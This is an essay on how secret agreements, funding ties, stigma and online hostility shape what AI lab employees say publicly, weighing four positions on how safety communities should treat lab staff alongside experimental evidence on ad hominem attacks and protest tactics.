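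The secrecy of these agreements matters more than the promise not to criticize. When ten people leave a company and none criticizes it, that is normally mildly reassuring. If we know that three of them signed agreements, we can ignore those three and still take some comfort from the silence of the other seven. But if the agreements are secret, we don't know whom to ignore, so the silence of all ten is much less reassuring.

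A start-up founder defended Anthropic by pointing out that both severance templates he had received, one from an investor and one from a law firm, contained the same two clauses. Companies want them because a dismissed employee can tell her side, while the company risks a lawsuit if it tells its own. Secrecy also stops the next person from demanding the same terms. Someone who refuses to sign an ordinary severance agreement loses a few weeks' or months' pay, not shares she has already earned.

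This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic set out to silence critics, and to think OpenAI's terms were much worse, but it doesn't make the silence any more informative. Nobody outside the company knows how many people signed. One person who left Anthropic in mid-2022 had signed a secret agreement and thought the company hadn't behaved that badly, while another who left a year later was never offered one.

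Employees who don't want to go public can also complain inside the company. In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee tested the anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, up to the point of sending a report. Complaints went to McCandlish, and anyone who didn't trust him could go to the board, where Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, was responsible for them. The employee agreed that this would be awkward for a complaint about the chief executive, and promised to suggest adding another board member. The employee also said that in practice people could raise such worries openly in the company's chat, and that colleagues would welcome it.

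### Friends and funders

Many people who study AI risk outside the labs depended for years on grants from Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith used to work. It was by far the biggest funder in the field, and much of its money came from Moskovitz, who had also invested in Anthropic.

One critic of the foundation described how this could discourage people from speaking. He said the foundation gave less and less money to people who seemed likely to embarrass it and didn't take the hint, though it never told anyone what not to say. He thought a grantee could safely mix criticism of Anthropic with praise, but would take a slight risk by saying that the company was harmful and ought to stop. He thought criticising OpenAI had become fairly safe, because the foundation's relations with that company had already broken down.

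He called his account speculative, and he was inferring motives that people had reasons to hide. He also runs an organisation that he said could no longer get money from the foundation. That might have made him resentful, but it also meant that he couldn't lose the foundation's funding by speaking. He gave examples of organisations that couldn't get funding, but none of grantees who had kept quiet about a lab to protect their grants.

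Others in the discussion offered different explanations. One doubted that there was a blacklist, since the foundation had only two people making grants for technical safety research and there weren't many good projects to support. Another said he had seen the foundation try to stop people from explaining the danger plainly to policymakers. He thought the foundation was usually wrong to do this, but acknowledged its reasonable worry about sending inexperienced people.

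Friendship may matter more than money. The critics of Open Philanthropy cited the economist Bryan Caplan's view that friendships are often the bigger conflict of interest, and complained that its senior staff were friends with Anthropic's. This is hard to test because grants are recorded, but nobody keeps a record of the essays people decide not to write about their friends.

### Talk that embarrasses colleagues

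In 2022 a researcher recalled trying to discuss the larger dangers of AI with colleagues at a big technology company's lab. Raising the subject was a faux pas, even over lunch, because it distracted people from their work, implied that work they cared about was harmful, and made the speaker look like a member of an odd internet subculture, probably with odd politics. Another commenter attributed this reluctance to AI researchers having promised human-level machines too often, which had taught serious people not to mention them.

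This is one person's memory of a group that wasn't trying to build human-level AI. But the same researcher held back on LessWrong too. After arguing that moral pressure from colleagues persuades engineers better than arguments do, the researcher mentioned having another suggestion but declined to share it because they didn't have enough standing on the forum to risk an unpopular idea.

At Anthropic, at least, employees no longer seem embarrassed to worry about extinction. When Coxon resigned, a colleague wrote approvingly that he had taken "the group chat public", according to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*. At other labs, the pressure on what people say may now come from what managers reward. Current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers told Palisade that labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who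 urge caution, The Standard reports.

### The cost of defending a lab

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, thinks most of his colleagues rarely argue with critics online because it is exhausting and because anyone who misremembers something is treated as a liar, quoted out of context and probably unable to correct the mistake. He wrote that a loud minority makes the community around AI safety "by far the most hostile and least charitable environment I spend any time in". He still argues with critics because he sometimes learns something useful.

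When somebody asked for examples of critics inventing a grievance, another commenter offered the dispute over whether Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier. It is a poor example, because Moskovitz and Branwen both say they got the impression of such a promise from Amodei himself.

McCandlish's reply about the secret agreements is a better test because the responses to it are public. He had come to answer one accusation, but besides the charge of lying, he got a list of demands about a bug bounty and the documents of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. One reader objected that company staff should be able to discuss one subject without having to answer for everything else. An employee who watched this might well decide never to post. Yet the people who pressed McCandlish were right that his statement was misleading, and they got a clearer answer by pressing. The thread shows both hostility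 and useful scrutiny, and counting angry comments wouldn't separate the two.

Hatfield-Dodds was comparing the forums with the other places where he spends time, and those may be very pleasant because he is a well-paid engineer. But if he is right that his colleagues stay away, readers of the forums will mostly see the case for the labs described by people who reject it.

### Whether a lab job harms a career

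Some people warn that working at an AI lab could count against someone later. One commenter said he would tell anyone who asked for career advice that many people now see such a job as immoral or misguided, and that more may in future. He wasn't endorsing that view, and he didn't mention anyone who had lost a job because of it. The warning is only a prediction for now, but even if it is wrong, it could persuade someone to refuse an offer or keep quiet about having accepted one.

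One withdrawn job offer that people in these circles have discussed concerned political opinions rather than the AI race. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI employee, says he accepted a job as a staff research scientist at Resolution, a nonprofit that does alignment research, and then told the organisation about a politics curriculum he runs, whose topics include racial differences in IQ. Resolution withdrew the offer. By his account, it feared that his public political opinions would make it harder to hire other researchers, and Geoffrey Irving, one of its founders, was more concerned about his tweets than about the curriculum. Irving told him that he would have done the same over equivalent left-wing opinions.

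Ngo thinks Resolution was wrong, both ethically and for the sake of its own research, though he credits it for making the offer despite knowing he was controversial. He doesn't say that it objected to his past work at a lab or to anything he had said about one. So his story shows that a researcher in this field can lose a job over public opinions, but it isn't evidence that people lose jobs for criticizing or defending the labs.

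### People who spoke anyway

In 2025 a LessWrong post called on safety researchers at the labs to say publicly, if they believed it, that they would prefer a ban on superintelligence to the current race. Several employees answered. One at OpenAI wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe "seems really bad". A colleague opposed any pause but supported his right to express his view. Another OpenAI employee said he felt good about speeding up capabilities at the company to build technology that helps more people. He also opposed a pause, and thought the chance of superintelligence killing or disempowering people in the next few decades was tiny.

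An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless". He said he regularly told colleagues this and faced few repercussions, but he wouldn't expect the same at other labs.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind declined to make the statement and gave the most detailed account of how the pressure works. He didn't expect the company to fire anyone for an opinion. But large companies let employees give interviews only if they trust them not to cause embarrassing headlines, and their press offices often insist on editing podcasts. An employee who said on a podcast that the whole race should stop would probably not be allowed on another. Senior managers might also come to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers and stop listening to them. He preferred to argue inside the company, where he thought he could do more good.

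He also didn't agree with the statement, because he thought a ban was politically impossible and other policies were more promising. He asked readers to remember that people who stay silent may disagree. Critics who assume that every silent employee agrees with them but is afraid to say so will overestimate their support, and so will a company that assumes every silent employee is content.

Soares answered that if alignment researchers sound cheerful in every interview, politicians will conclude that the experts have the problem under control. A former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind added that he no longer agreed with the argument for working quietly from inside. At OpenAI he had felt a vague fear of speaking publicly, even when he hardly minded whether he stayed. Looking back, he often couldn't name anything specific worth fearing.

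The call to speak also put pressure on safety researchers, because it proposed that people treat them differently depending on what they said. One commenter predicted that if such statements became expected, people would soon push researchers to say more than they believed.

By the summer of 2026, speaking had become much easier. In July more than 1,300 lab employees signed an open letter asking for ways to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. This was a much milder request than calling for a ban, and a manager can hardly punish 1,300 people. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that in September, hours before Coxon's posts, OpenAI's vice-president of research Aidan Clark wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

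Coxon's accusation was more severe, but colleagues who kept their jobs endorsed much of it. They included Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic. Marks wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior people worry more. Nolan points out that earlier resignations hadn't drawn this kind of public support from inside. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that even Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but he feared that it would have to if the race went on.

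A chief executive agreed with him, which suggests that staff at Anthropic can now talk about extinction quite safely. The agreement is weaker evidence about whether they could safely accuse a particular manager of hiding a test result.

Later that month, Palisade Research published interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on frominside.ai. It first released 12 of the 22 it had recorded. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said on camera that the labs were racing "kind of blindfolded". Nanda said he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't think his work directly reduced the danger. According to SMARTmania, the only person from Anthropic was Jeffrey Ladish, who had already left. Palisade says it broadly agrees with Coxon, so people who think the labs are doing well had little reason to volunteer.

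David Robinson, another OpenAI employee who worked on safety, left in early October and said the company wasn't taking the necessary care (Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) links to the reports).

Companies may tolerate all this partly because they need their staff. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that labs are scared of employees deciding that they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. If so, a sought-after researcher can speak much more freely than a receptionist.

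Many still speak only anonymously. The Straits Times describes employees of several labs meeting in encrypted chats and at private dinners to discuss how to warn the public. In November Axios interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with the arguments inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* reports that several employees feared their executives would choose profit over safety. But some researchers remain confident that people will always be able to outsmart and control AI, according to Wright's (2026) summary of the Axios interviews in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*.

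### The people nobody hears

Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 300 think the race should stop and 700 think it should continue. Ten critics speak publicly, but only five defenders do, because the rest don't want the abuse they would get. An outsider hears from twice as many critics as defenders, even though defenders outnumber critics inside the lab by more than two to one.

Now suppose that secret agreements silence eight of the ten critics. The outsider hears two critics and five defenders, which is very close to the true proportion, but only because the two distortions happen to cancel out. Nobody could tell this from listening. To correct for the silence, we would need to know how strong each pressure is, and the cases above show only that they exist.

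Resignations distort the picture further. If 100 of the 300 critics leave, an honest survey of the remaining 900 employees would find that 22% oppose the race, down from 30%. The drop would make it look as though the company had reassured people, even though nobody had changed their mind.

Private conversations have the same problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs a research group, says that many former colleagues have contacted him with their worries since the attack on Hugging Face. He is probably telling the truth, but people who are worried about AI are much more likely than others to contact a famous critic.

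An anonymous survey would help if somebody outside the company ran it and included people who had left in the past two years or so. It should ask whether the race ought to slow down, whether respondents have ever said so in public and, if not, why not. Comparing private answers with public statements would show how much each side holds back. The survey would also test Marks's claim that senior people worry more.

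Employees might not trust a promise of anonymity, especially on a small team. Researchers who study sensitive opinions get around this with a list experiment. Half the staff, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "My company should stop training more capable models." Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 2.1 on average and the second with 2.4, then about 30% hold the sensitive opinion, and even the person running the survey usually can't tell who they are. But the estimate is rough. With 500 people in each group, it could easily be wrong by ten percentage points.

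*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with safety experts and lists earlier projects by AI Impacts, Vael Gates and Rob Bensinger that asked AI researchers or people who work on AI risk for their views. These projects can show what people in the field think, but they weren't designed to measure opinion across a whole lab, from its engineers to its accountants. The writer Jasmine Sun has held long off-the-record interviews with researchers at frontier labs. According to Qureshi, she found a wide variety of motives, including real optimism, a belief that the technology is inevitable, fear of ending up in a permanent underclass, and a wish to build a worthy successor to humanity. People probably speak more frankly off the record, but her interviews include only those who agreed to talk to her.

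A lab could run such a survey cheaply, since it already has contact details for everyone it would survey. Before seeing the results, it would have to commit to publishing them. Otherwise, only companies that liked their results would publish them.

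## Four positions on how safety communities should treat lab staff

People who think the race is wrong meet lab employees at parties, share houses with them and argue with them on LessWrong. They disagree about how to treat these employees. One group wants to make AI work shameful. A second would condemn only particular misconduct, such as breaking a promise. A third accepts condemnation but wants to keep it out of technical discussions, and a fourth wants to avoid turning the two sides into enemies.

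### Making the work shameful

Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who urged critics to call people evil when they do evil things, wants the public to see the AI industry's work as shameful. He would denounce people who lead, work for, fund or lobby for AI companies, or who defend them on social media. He includes safety staff, because he thinks their work often just makes the companies look responsible.

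Miller's main argument is that if critics say AI companies are recklessly endangering every child on Earth but stay on friendly terms with the staff, ordinary people will conclude that the critics don't really believe it. After all, when somebody threatens a child, her parents denounce him and rally other people against him. Miller suspects that critics hold back because lab employees are often their friends and housemates and seem like members of the same tribe.

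One commenter objected that calling people evil closes off communication and makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually. Miller accepted that his approach would polarize people, but answered that safety experts had spent a decade talking politely to AI developers with little result, and that critics should polarize people while they still have some leverage. He added that lab employees, after they had felt intense shame and lost friends, could redeem themselves by leaving, telling the public what they had seen and joining the fight against superintelligence.

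In a 2023 essay, Miller had described how this might slow AI, though he only predicted a backlash and didn't say whether it would be good. He expected researchers to leave for well-paid work in gaming or cybersecurity, and investors who avoid tobacco and weapons to avoid AI too. Even landlords and caterers might turn AI people away. He thought AI researchers were especially vulnerable because they are used to admiration, whereas decades of hostility have toughened people who study subjects like the genetics of behaviour. He also thought stigma makes treaties easier, citing chemical weapons, which governments banned after the public saw their effects in the First World War.

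A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum had made a related complaint in about 2022. The writer kept meeting people who improved or sold AI models, although much of the community seemed to think this was about the worst thing a person could do. The writer asked why, if effective altruists gain status by doing good, they don't lose it by doing harm. The writer guessed that at least a fifth of the community considered ordinary capabilities work terrible, but had seen no open fight about it.

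Some people replied that if careful engineers avoided the labs, careless ones would take their places. Others said that a small community can't successfully ostracize a much larger field, or that a capabilities job is good training for safety work. Four years later, the person who made the training argument said the complaint had been much closer to the truth than his reply. But he added that both of them should have asked, before deciding whom to shun, whether anybody could tell capabilities research from alignment research. This is a serious practical problem for anyone who wants to stigmatize only capabilities work. Miller avoids it by condemning safety staff too, but that means shaming some people whose work may reduce the danger.

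The complainant also suggested a position between tolerance and ostracism. Members of the complainant's cryptocurrency investment group had to promise in advance to give away everything they made above $2 million after tax, and they didn't expect anyone to trust their good intentions without such a promise. It is less obvious what a capabilities researcher should promise, but she might commit to moving to safety work by a certain date.

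Miller's plan assumes that most lab employees know they are probably increasing the risk of extinction and stay for the money. If Drake Thomas of Anthropic is right that most of them don't believe they are doing harm, many will feel innocent and may conclude that their critics are unreasonable. The plan would also backfire if shame drove out the most conscientious people and left the labs to those who don't care. Another commenter pointed out that if you help ostracize someone as evil and turn out to be wrong, you owe them more than an apology.

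### Soares's case for courage

Miller was replying to Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, but Soares was writing about how to describe the danger, not how to treat the people who cause it. By courage, Soares means plainly naming what you think is the real problem. He says you can do this politely, for example by telling a senator that he doesn't have to agree and offering to work together on other things.

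Suppose a campaigner thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone. If she tells a senator only that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons, Soares would call that cowardly, even though the claim is true, because she has left out her main worry. He would also call it cowardly to argue that even a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention when she thinks the chance is large.

Soares advised the people drafting SB 1047, the failed California bill, to be much more explicit about extinction. One of them took the bill's failure as evidence that his advice was wrong, since even the mild version had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought politicians had mistaken the bill for red tape on an ordinary industry. He also thought that asking only for annual reports looked suspicious if everyone might die. But he admitted that the bill's failure was consistent with both views.

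He found better evidence in the reactions to his book. He and his co-author approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. That is encouraging, but the group is small, and most elected officials declined to comment publicly. The praise also doesn't show that a blunter bill would have passed.

One commenter warned that when a speaker treats a claim as obvious, listeners who don't find it obvious feel uncomfortable and may think that asking why would make them look stupid. Soares agreed that speakers should take account of what their listeners believe, and said he didn't want anyone to pretend. Another commenter, who doesn't share Soares's view that building superintelligence would kill everyone, agreed with his advice about tone. He thought people should find a claim they can confidently defend, such as that society should do more about the risk, and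 state it without shame.

Both Soares and Miller argue that people doubt a warning if the speaker's behaviour doesn't match it. But Miller's conclusion, unlike Soares's, also depends on what lab employees know. If a lorry is heading for a playground and the driver hasn't noticed, a mother will scream at him to stop, and nobody will doubt her fear just because she doesn't call him wicked. If he had seen the children and kept driving, she would have reason to denounce him.

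Soares's advice assumes almost nothing about lab staff, and a critic can follow it whichever of the four positions she takes. It would be bad advice if blunt warnings made listeners less willing to act than mild ones do.

### Condemning misconduct but not the job

Social censure means using rebuke, loss of standing or exclusion to punish someone for what he has done. In his argument with Miller, Thomas accepted censure for particular acts but not for working at a lab.

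Greenblatt, in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, reached a similar view by considering which norms already exist. He didn't think there was a strong norm against speeding up a dangerous technology when you believe your own efforts will do good. But he thought there were strong norms against hiding the fact that your product might kill everyone, or making the risk sound smaller than you think it is. He concluded that, under these norms, ordinary employees don't deserve condemnation, but leaders of AI companies do unless they have been frank about their views. He was unsure about this and noted that people disagree about what the norms are.

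Accusations about particular conduct are also easier to check. In one dispute about Anthropic, a LessWrong commenter asked critics to focus on a few well-supported claims that the company had violated a clear standard before discussing what those violations implied about its character. He thought that a long list of weaker accusations mostly created distrust and established nothing that everyone could accept. Critics can follow this advice and still be harsh. Another commenter was open to LessWrong being more hostile to OpenAI, but said that demanding standards should improve criticism without softening it.

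People who take this approach assume that lab employees accept ordinary rules about honesty and keeping promises, and can therefore recognise a fair accusation. Most of them surely do. But an engineer might openly say that AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, never break a promise, and spend every day making models more capable. She would have done nothing to deserve censure under these rules. If the moral case against building superintelligence is right, and she has no good defence for taking part, then the rules allow work that is far worse than the lies they forbid.

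This position depends on whether a reasonable person can be justified in working at a lab. If so, critics should judge lab employees by how they behave there. If not, critics have to condemn the choice of job as well. Either way, someone who wants to stigmatize the industry can accept every well-founded accusation of misconduct and add others.

### Keeping censure out of technical discussion

Critics also have to decide where to make their accusations. Greenblatt started a discussion of this by arguing that more of the debate about AI should move from X to LessWrong, despite LessWrong's many problems. He wanted readers to behave more like researchers, for example by emailing an author about a mistake before posting about it. He thought their criticism should be less rude, though not necessarily less hostile.

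A lab employee answered that the forum was already admirably welcoming. He couldn't imagine a vegan forum letting meat company employees post, even if they worked on humane treatment. An OpenAI employee asked anyone who wanted to impose social costs on lab staff to do it outside LessWrong. He said rudeness wouldn't make him quit OpenAI, but it could make him stop posting. He thought it would be unhealthy if the only safety discussions that affected frontier models took place inside the labs.

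Someone replied that LessWrong is a community as well as a technical journal, and that its discussions influence what many organisations do. He thought its members should therefore gain or lose standing for their actions on or off the site, but he agreed that not every post should be a place to discuss lab employees.

Sam Marks of Anthropic, speaking for himself, then explained why he doesn't post more. The main reason is that he is busy, and people waiting for him to do something can see him commenting. He also finds that people sometimes lose curiosity about a technical question and start trying to change Anthropic, or assume he shares the company's view. He worries that hostile readers will quote him out of context and that others will mistake a casual remark for a promise.

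Marks thinks it is legitimate to censure AI developers and their employees if you believe they are doing harm. But he would prefer people to do it on X, or at least keep it separate from discussion of the question itself. He suggested that critics write "My understanding is that many Anthropic staff believe...", so that he doesn't have to answer for a view he may not hold. He also suggested they say clearly when they are moving from a technical point to what Anthropic ought to do.

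One reader thought that criticism spills into technical threads because Anthropic's leaders don't reliably answer it anywhere else. He said he would support keeping other discussions on topic if the leaders took questions on LessWrong every three months. That seems fair, since Marks shouldn't have to answer for Dario Amodei every time Marks comments on an experiment, but Amodei should answer criticism somewhere.

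Greenblatt agreed with Marks about technical discussions and said he was making no claim about other places. But he doubted that it helps to treat people as morally reprehensible for doing something that no reasonably widespread norm forbids.

A critic thought this was confused. He said people need to keep track of right and wrong when society doesn't do it for them, and that norms change partly because somebody starts enforcing them. His example was a businesswoman who announces that she won't work with liars, even though many people around her tolerate lying. She will lose some deals, but she may attract honest partners and give other people a reason to behave better. Greenblatt found the example reasonable. He replied that he had already said social costs might be productive, and that imposing them is different from treating someone as morally reprehensible.

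They still disagreed about whether it makes sense to condemn people before a norm exists. Suppose ten researchers would each refuse to work with lab employees if enough of the others did. Anna would refuse on her own, Ben would join once one person had refused, Carla once two people had, and so on up to nine. Then all ten end up refusing. Now suppose Ben waits for two people instead of one. Anna refuses alone and nobody follows her, even though opinion in the group has hardly changed. The critic is right that no norm would begin without people like Anna, but Greenblatt may still be right that she will achieve nothing. She can't easily tell beforehand which group she is in.

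The critic also said he had heard Greenblatt asking for less "conflict theory" and more "mistake theory", terms that Scott Alexander popularised. According to mistake theory, people disagree mainly because somebody has made an error, which evidence and argument can correct. According to conflict theory, they disagree mainly because they want different things, and often use arguments as weapons. If an engineer says that a rival will have the same model within six months, a mistake theorist will check how far the rival has got. A conflict theorist will notice that the engineer's shares are worth millions and expect him to find another excuse if this one fails.

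The critic thought that appeals to mistake theory had often hidden real conflicts. He had a point, but the engineer may fit both theories. The engineer may sincerely believe something false because he would lose a fortune if he stopped believing it. Evidence may not change his mind, but it would still be untrue to call him a liar. Asking him in advance what would make him stop the work is one way to tell which theory fits him better. If it happens and he carries on with a new excuse, conflict theory does.

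Marks's proposal assumes that lab employees have useful things to say and mostly argue honestly. If confidentiality prevented them from saying anything useful, forums would have little reason to make them comfortable. Some questions also can't be answered without considering people's conduct. Whether a company's safety policy will hold, for example, depends partly on whether its leaders keep their word.

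A forum that allows accusations can still limit the damage done by false ones. In *Epistemic range of motion and LessWrong moderation*, Habryka and Alfour agree that readers should be able to easily find the response to a clearly wrong claim. Alfour dislikes the usual pattern, in which fewer people see the response than the claim, because it rewards people who make many careless criticisms.

Someone could hold any of the other positions and still keep moral condemnation out of technical discussion. Even Miller could follow Marks's suggestion by denouncing lab staff on X and using LessWrong to discuss their experiments.

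### Avoiding enmity

Eevee (2023) wants more restraint than Marks does. *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* describes a party where someone jokingly criticised a friend for working at a large AI organisation. Eevee accepted criticism of organisations but asked effective altruists (EAs) not to scrutinise one another's career choices unless invited to. Eevee argued that outsiders rarely know why somebody took a job, and that people respond badly to unsolicited advice. Eevee also argued that because nobody knows which safety strategy will work, it is better to cooperate with everyone who is trying in good faith. Many readers thought the post was meant to protect capabilities researchers, so Eevee edited it to clarify that it was about safety staff at the labs.

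Several commenters objected. One, Larks, would tell a friend not to drive drunk even if the friend hadn't asked. Another, levin, thought Eevee was putting the community's warmth ahead of its members' effects on the rest of the world, and that people should ask how to express their concerns kindly, not whether to express them.

levin also argued that we find out whether someone is acting in good faith partly by raising an objection and listening to the answer. The example was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder gave heavily to effective altruist causes and stole from his customers. If people had suspected fraud and confronted the staff, they might have learned something important.

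Eevee replied that safety employees had probably already considered the obvious objections to their jobs. Habryka doubted it, and warned that a lab can call an ordinary product job "safety" to recruit idealists. Another commenter, Søren Elverlin, had politely asked an Anthropic developer about his work. The man worked on capabilities, put the chance of doom at 50%, and didn't seem to have thought much about safety. This was only one conversation, and not with a safety employee, but if most lab employees are like him, Eevee's rule would protect them from questions they need to hear.

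Part of the plea still holds despite these objections. Larks thought that effective altruists might do a lot of good at the labs, and that most of them were better described as disagreeing about strategy than as selling out.

*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a LessWrong post from 2026, makes the narrower request that people not promote enmity. The writer argues that telling two groups they hate each other can help to make it true, and that enemies generally don't look for a solution that suits them both. People in conflict may work hard to find one, so the writer doesn't object to conflict itself. The main example is a public post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, told the US Secretary of War that AI company leaders would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. The writer doubted this and was surprised that none of the most prominent replies asked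 whether saying it was helpful.

Suspicion can prevent an agreement that would benefit both sides. Suppose a lab and its critics could agree on an outside audit worth 10 points to each side, and each side loses 2 points by negotiating. If the critics think there is a 90% chance that the lab will negotiate honestly, they expect to gain 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 points by trying. If they think the chance is only 10%, they expect to lose 1 point (0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1), so they won't try. The lab sees them refuse to talk and becomes more suspicious of them.

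Some readers replied that enmity can be one-sided, and that if a lab already treats the public as an obstacle, people may be worse off without a warning. The writer agreed that such warnings can be useful but thought Yudkowsky was stirring up hostility on both sides.

Another reader worried about honesty. He thought Amodei and Sam Altman obviously had a worse relationship than ordinary competitors, and that people who make plans for AI often assume the two can work together. If they can't, he thought somebody should say so, even if that makes matters slightly worse. This is a strong objection, because any voluntary pause would depend on the two men trusting each other.

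The harshest reply was that people who insist on building something that will probably destroy humanity are enemies, and that society should restrain them as it would a mad scientist who experiments on people without their consent. Another commenter agreed that someone should stop them, but wanted critics to condemn their actions without calling them murderers. Someone who comes to think of himself as a bad person may do other bad things, and people who might have changed his mind may give up on him. The commenter also thought "mass manslaughterer" would be more accurate, which seems right, since it doesn't imply that anyone means to kill.

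The case against enmity depends on lab employees being open to persuasion or a deal. Many of them seem to be, judging by the number who signed the open letter in July 2026. It is harder to say whether their leaders are, and critics would have good reason to stop negotiating with a company that broke its agreements whenever it gained by doing so. Someone who wants to avoid enmity can still speak as bluntly as Soares and condemn a broken promise, but can't join Miller in calling lab staff traitors to their species. Even Miller would take them back if they left.

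## What experiments and past campaigns show about condemnation

Miller expects shame to drive researchers out of AI, and Eevee expects unwanted criticism to put people off. Psychologists and sociologists have tested similar predictions on students, voters, tax avoiders and drink-drivers, but hardly ever on well-paid specialists.

### What strangers believe after an attack

When a critic attacks a lab employee online, most readers know neither of them. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, tested how such attacks affect readers' beliefs. They gave 439 students at American colleges a list of scientific claims, each from a named researcher. Some claims came with an extra sentence attacking the study, the researcher or both. For example, after the claim that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers, a student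 might read that the study had no control group, or that the manufacturer had paid the researcher as a consultant for more than eight years. The students then rated each claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose".

Barnes and colleagues repeated the experiment with 199 adults from an online panel. The table shows how many points each attack took off the average rating.

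| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study has a flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The researcher faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The researcher faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| An interested company pays the researcher | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The researcher's degree is from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues think the researcher is sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

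The insults about the researcher's degree and sloppiness had no reliable effect. The other four attacks had about equal effects, so mentioning a company's money lowered readers' opinion of a claim about as much as pointing out a flaw in the study. Barnes and colleagues had expected the flaw to matter more. They suggest that readers react more to doubts about a scientist's honesty than about his ability. The questionnaire's wording may explain part of the difference, though, because it presented the payments as fact and the sloppiness only as other people's opinion.

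A critic can therefore probably make strangers doubt an engineer by mentioning her shares, even when they could check her claim without trusting her. A lab's defender could do the same to a campaigner paid by donors who fear AI. The tactic works whether or not the claim is true. It should work less well on people who already follow the dispute, since Barnes and colleagues chose claims that nobody would have firm views about, and made some of them up. They didn't test moral insults, so their results don't show what happens when somebody calls a researcher evil.

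Rudeness can affect onlookers too. In *The “Nasty Effect”* (2014), Anderson, Brossard and colleagues showed more than 1,000 Americans a balanced news story about nanosilver, a new material with risks and benefits. Half saw rude comments underneath and half saw civil ones. The rude comments polarised readers, making their view of the risk depend more on how religious they were and whether they already supported the technology. Brossard said in a radio interview, WFDD's *Nasty Effect*, that the comments were "quite tame", so real ones might have a stronger effect.

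A replication in Zurich, *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* (2020), found no effect for nanotechnology. It found one for nuclear power, but that effect depended on people's existing attitudes. The study had 162 participants split between the two technologies, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. AI in 2026 is more like nuclear power than nanotechnology, because most people have already heard a lot about it. If insults mainly harden existing opinions, they will polarise people, as Miller accepted.

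### Extreme protest and its moderate neighbours

Campaigners care about public support partly because politicians respond to it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on mobilising people about AI risks, describes that link as complex but well established.

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on how protest affects support for a movement, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia. The movements included campaigns for animal rights, against Donald Trump and against abortion. People supported a movement less when its members took extreme actions, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five of the six experiments they also supported its cause less, largely regardless of their politics. They thought the extreme actions were immoral and identified less with the people who took them.

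Activists may not expect extreme tactics to lose them public support. An earlier draft, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, reports that activists were willing to use such tactics because they believed these would win people over. The draft's definition of extreme tactics includes "inflammatory rhetoric", which might cover calling engineers evil. But blocking a road is very different from writing a harsh essay, and the public may not react to both in the same way. An outside expert told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the findings also need testing in other cultures and political settings.

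James Ozden, who founded the research group Social Change Lab, has a different objection to *Feinberg et al., 2020*. He points out that the experimenters showed every participant a protest, whereas in real life an extreme protest reaches far more people than a polite one. If a polite march reaches 100,000 people and wins over 4% of them, it gains 4,000 supporters. A blockade that reaches 5 million people and wins over only 1% gains 50,000. But the wider reach helps only if the blockade wins over more people than it puts off. If it instead puts off 1% on balance, the movement loses 50,000 supporters.

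Surveys during real protests partly support Ozden. Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* reports three YouGov polls of about 2,000 people each, taken before, during and after most of a wave of road and oil-terminal blockades in 2022. Support for climate policies didn't fall, but there was no comparison group, so other news in those weeks could have hidden a small drop.

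A movement's extremists might also make its moderates look reasonable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the second, some participants read about an invented climate group that held peaceful marches. Others read that the group damaged oil companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. Support for the moderates averaged 69.3 points among people who had read about the marches and 73.2 among those who had read about the damage and violence. This is a small effect, roughly a seventh of a standard deviation, and the first experiment, on animal rights, found one of about the same size.

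The violent group lost far more support than the moderate group gained. Extreme demands without extreme tactics didn't help the moderates. Miller's demands go further than most, but denouncing people is much milder than throwing stones at them, so it isn't clear that moderates would benefit from his campaign. Even if violence against lab staff did move a poll by four points, that wouldn't justify it.

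Simpson and colleagues admit that their design favours this result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other and could easily compare them. They add that opponents might persuade the public that the two groups are one. Opponents could easily do this to critics of AI, who post on the same forums, go to the same parties and recommend the same books.

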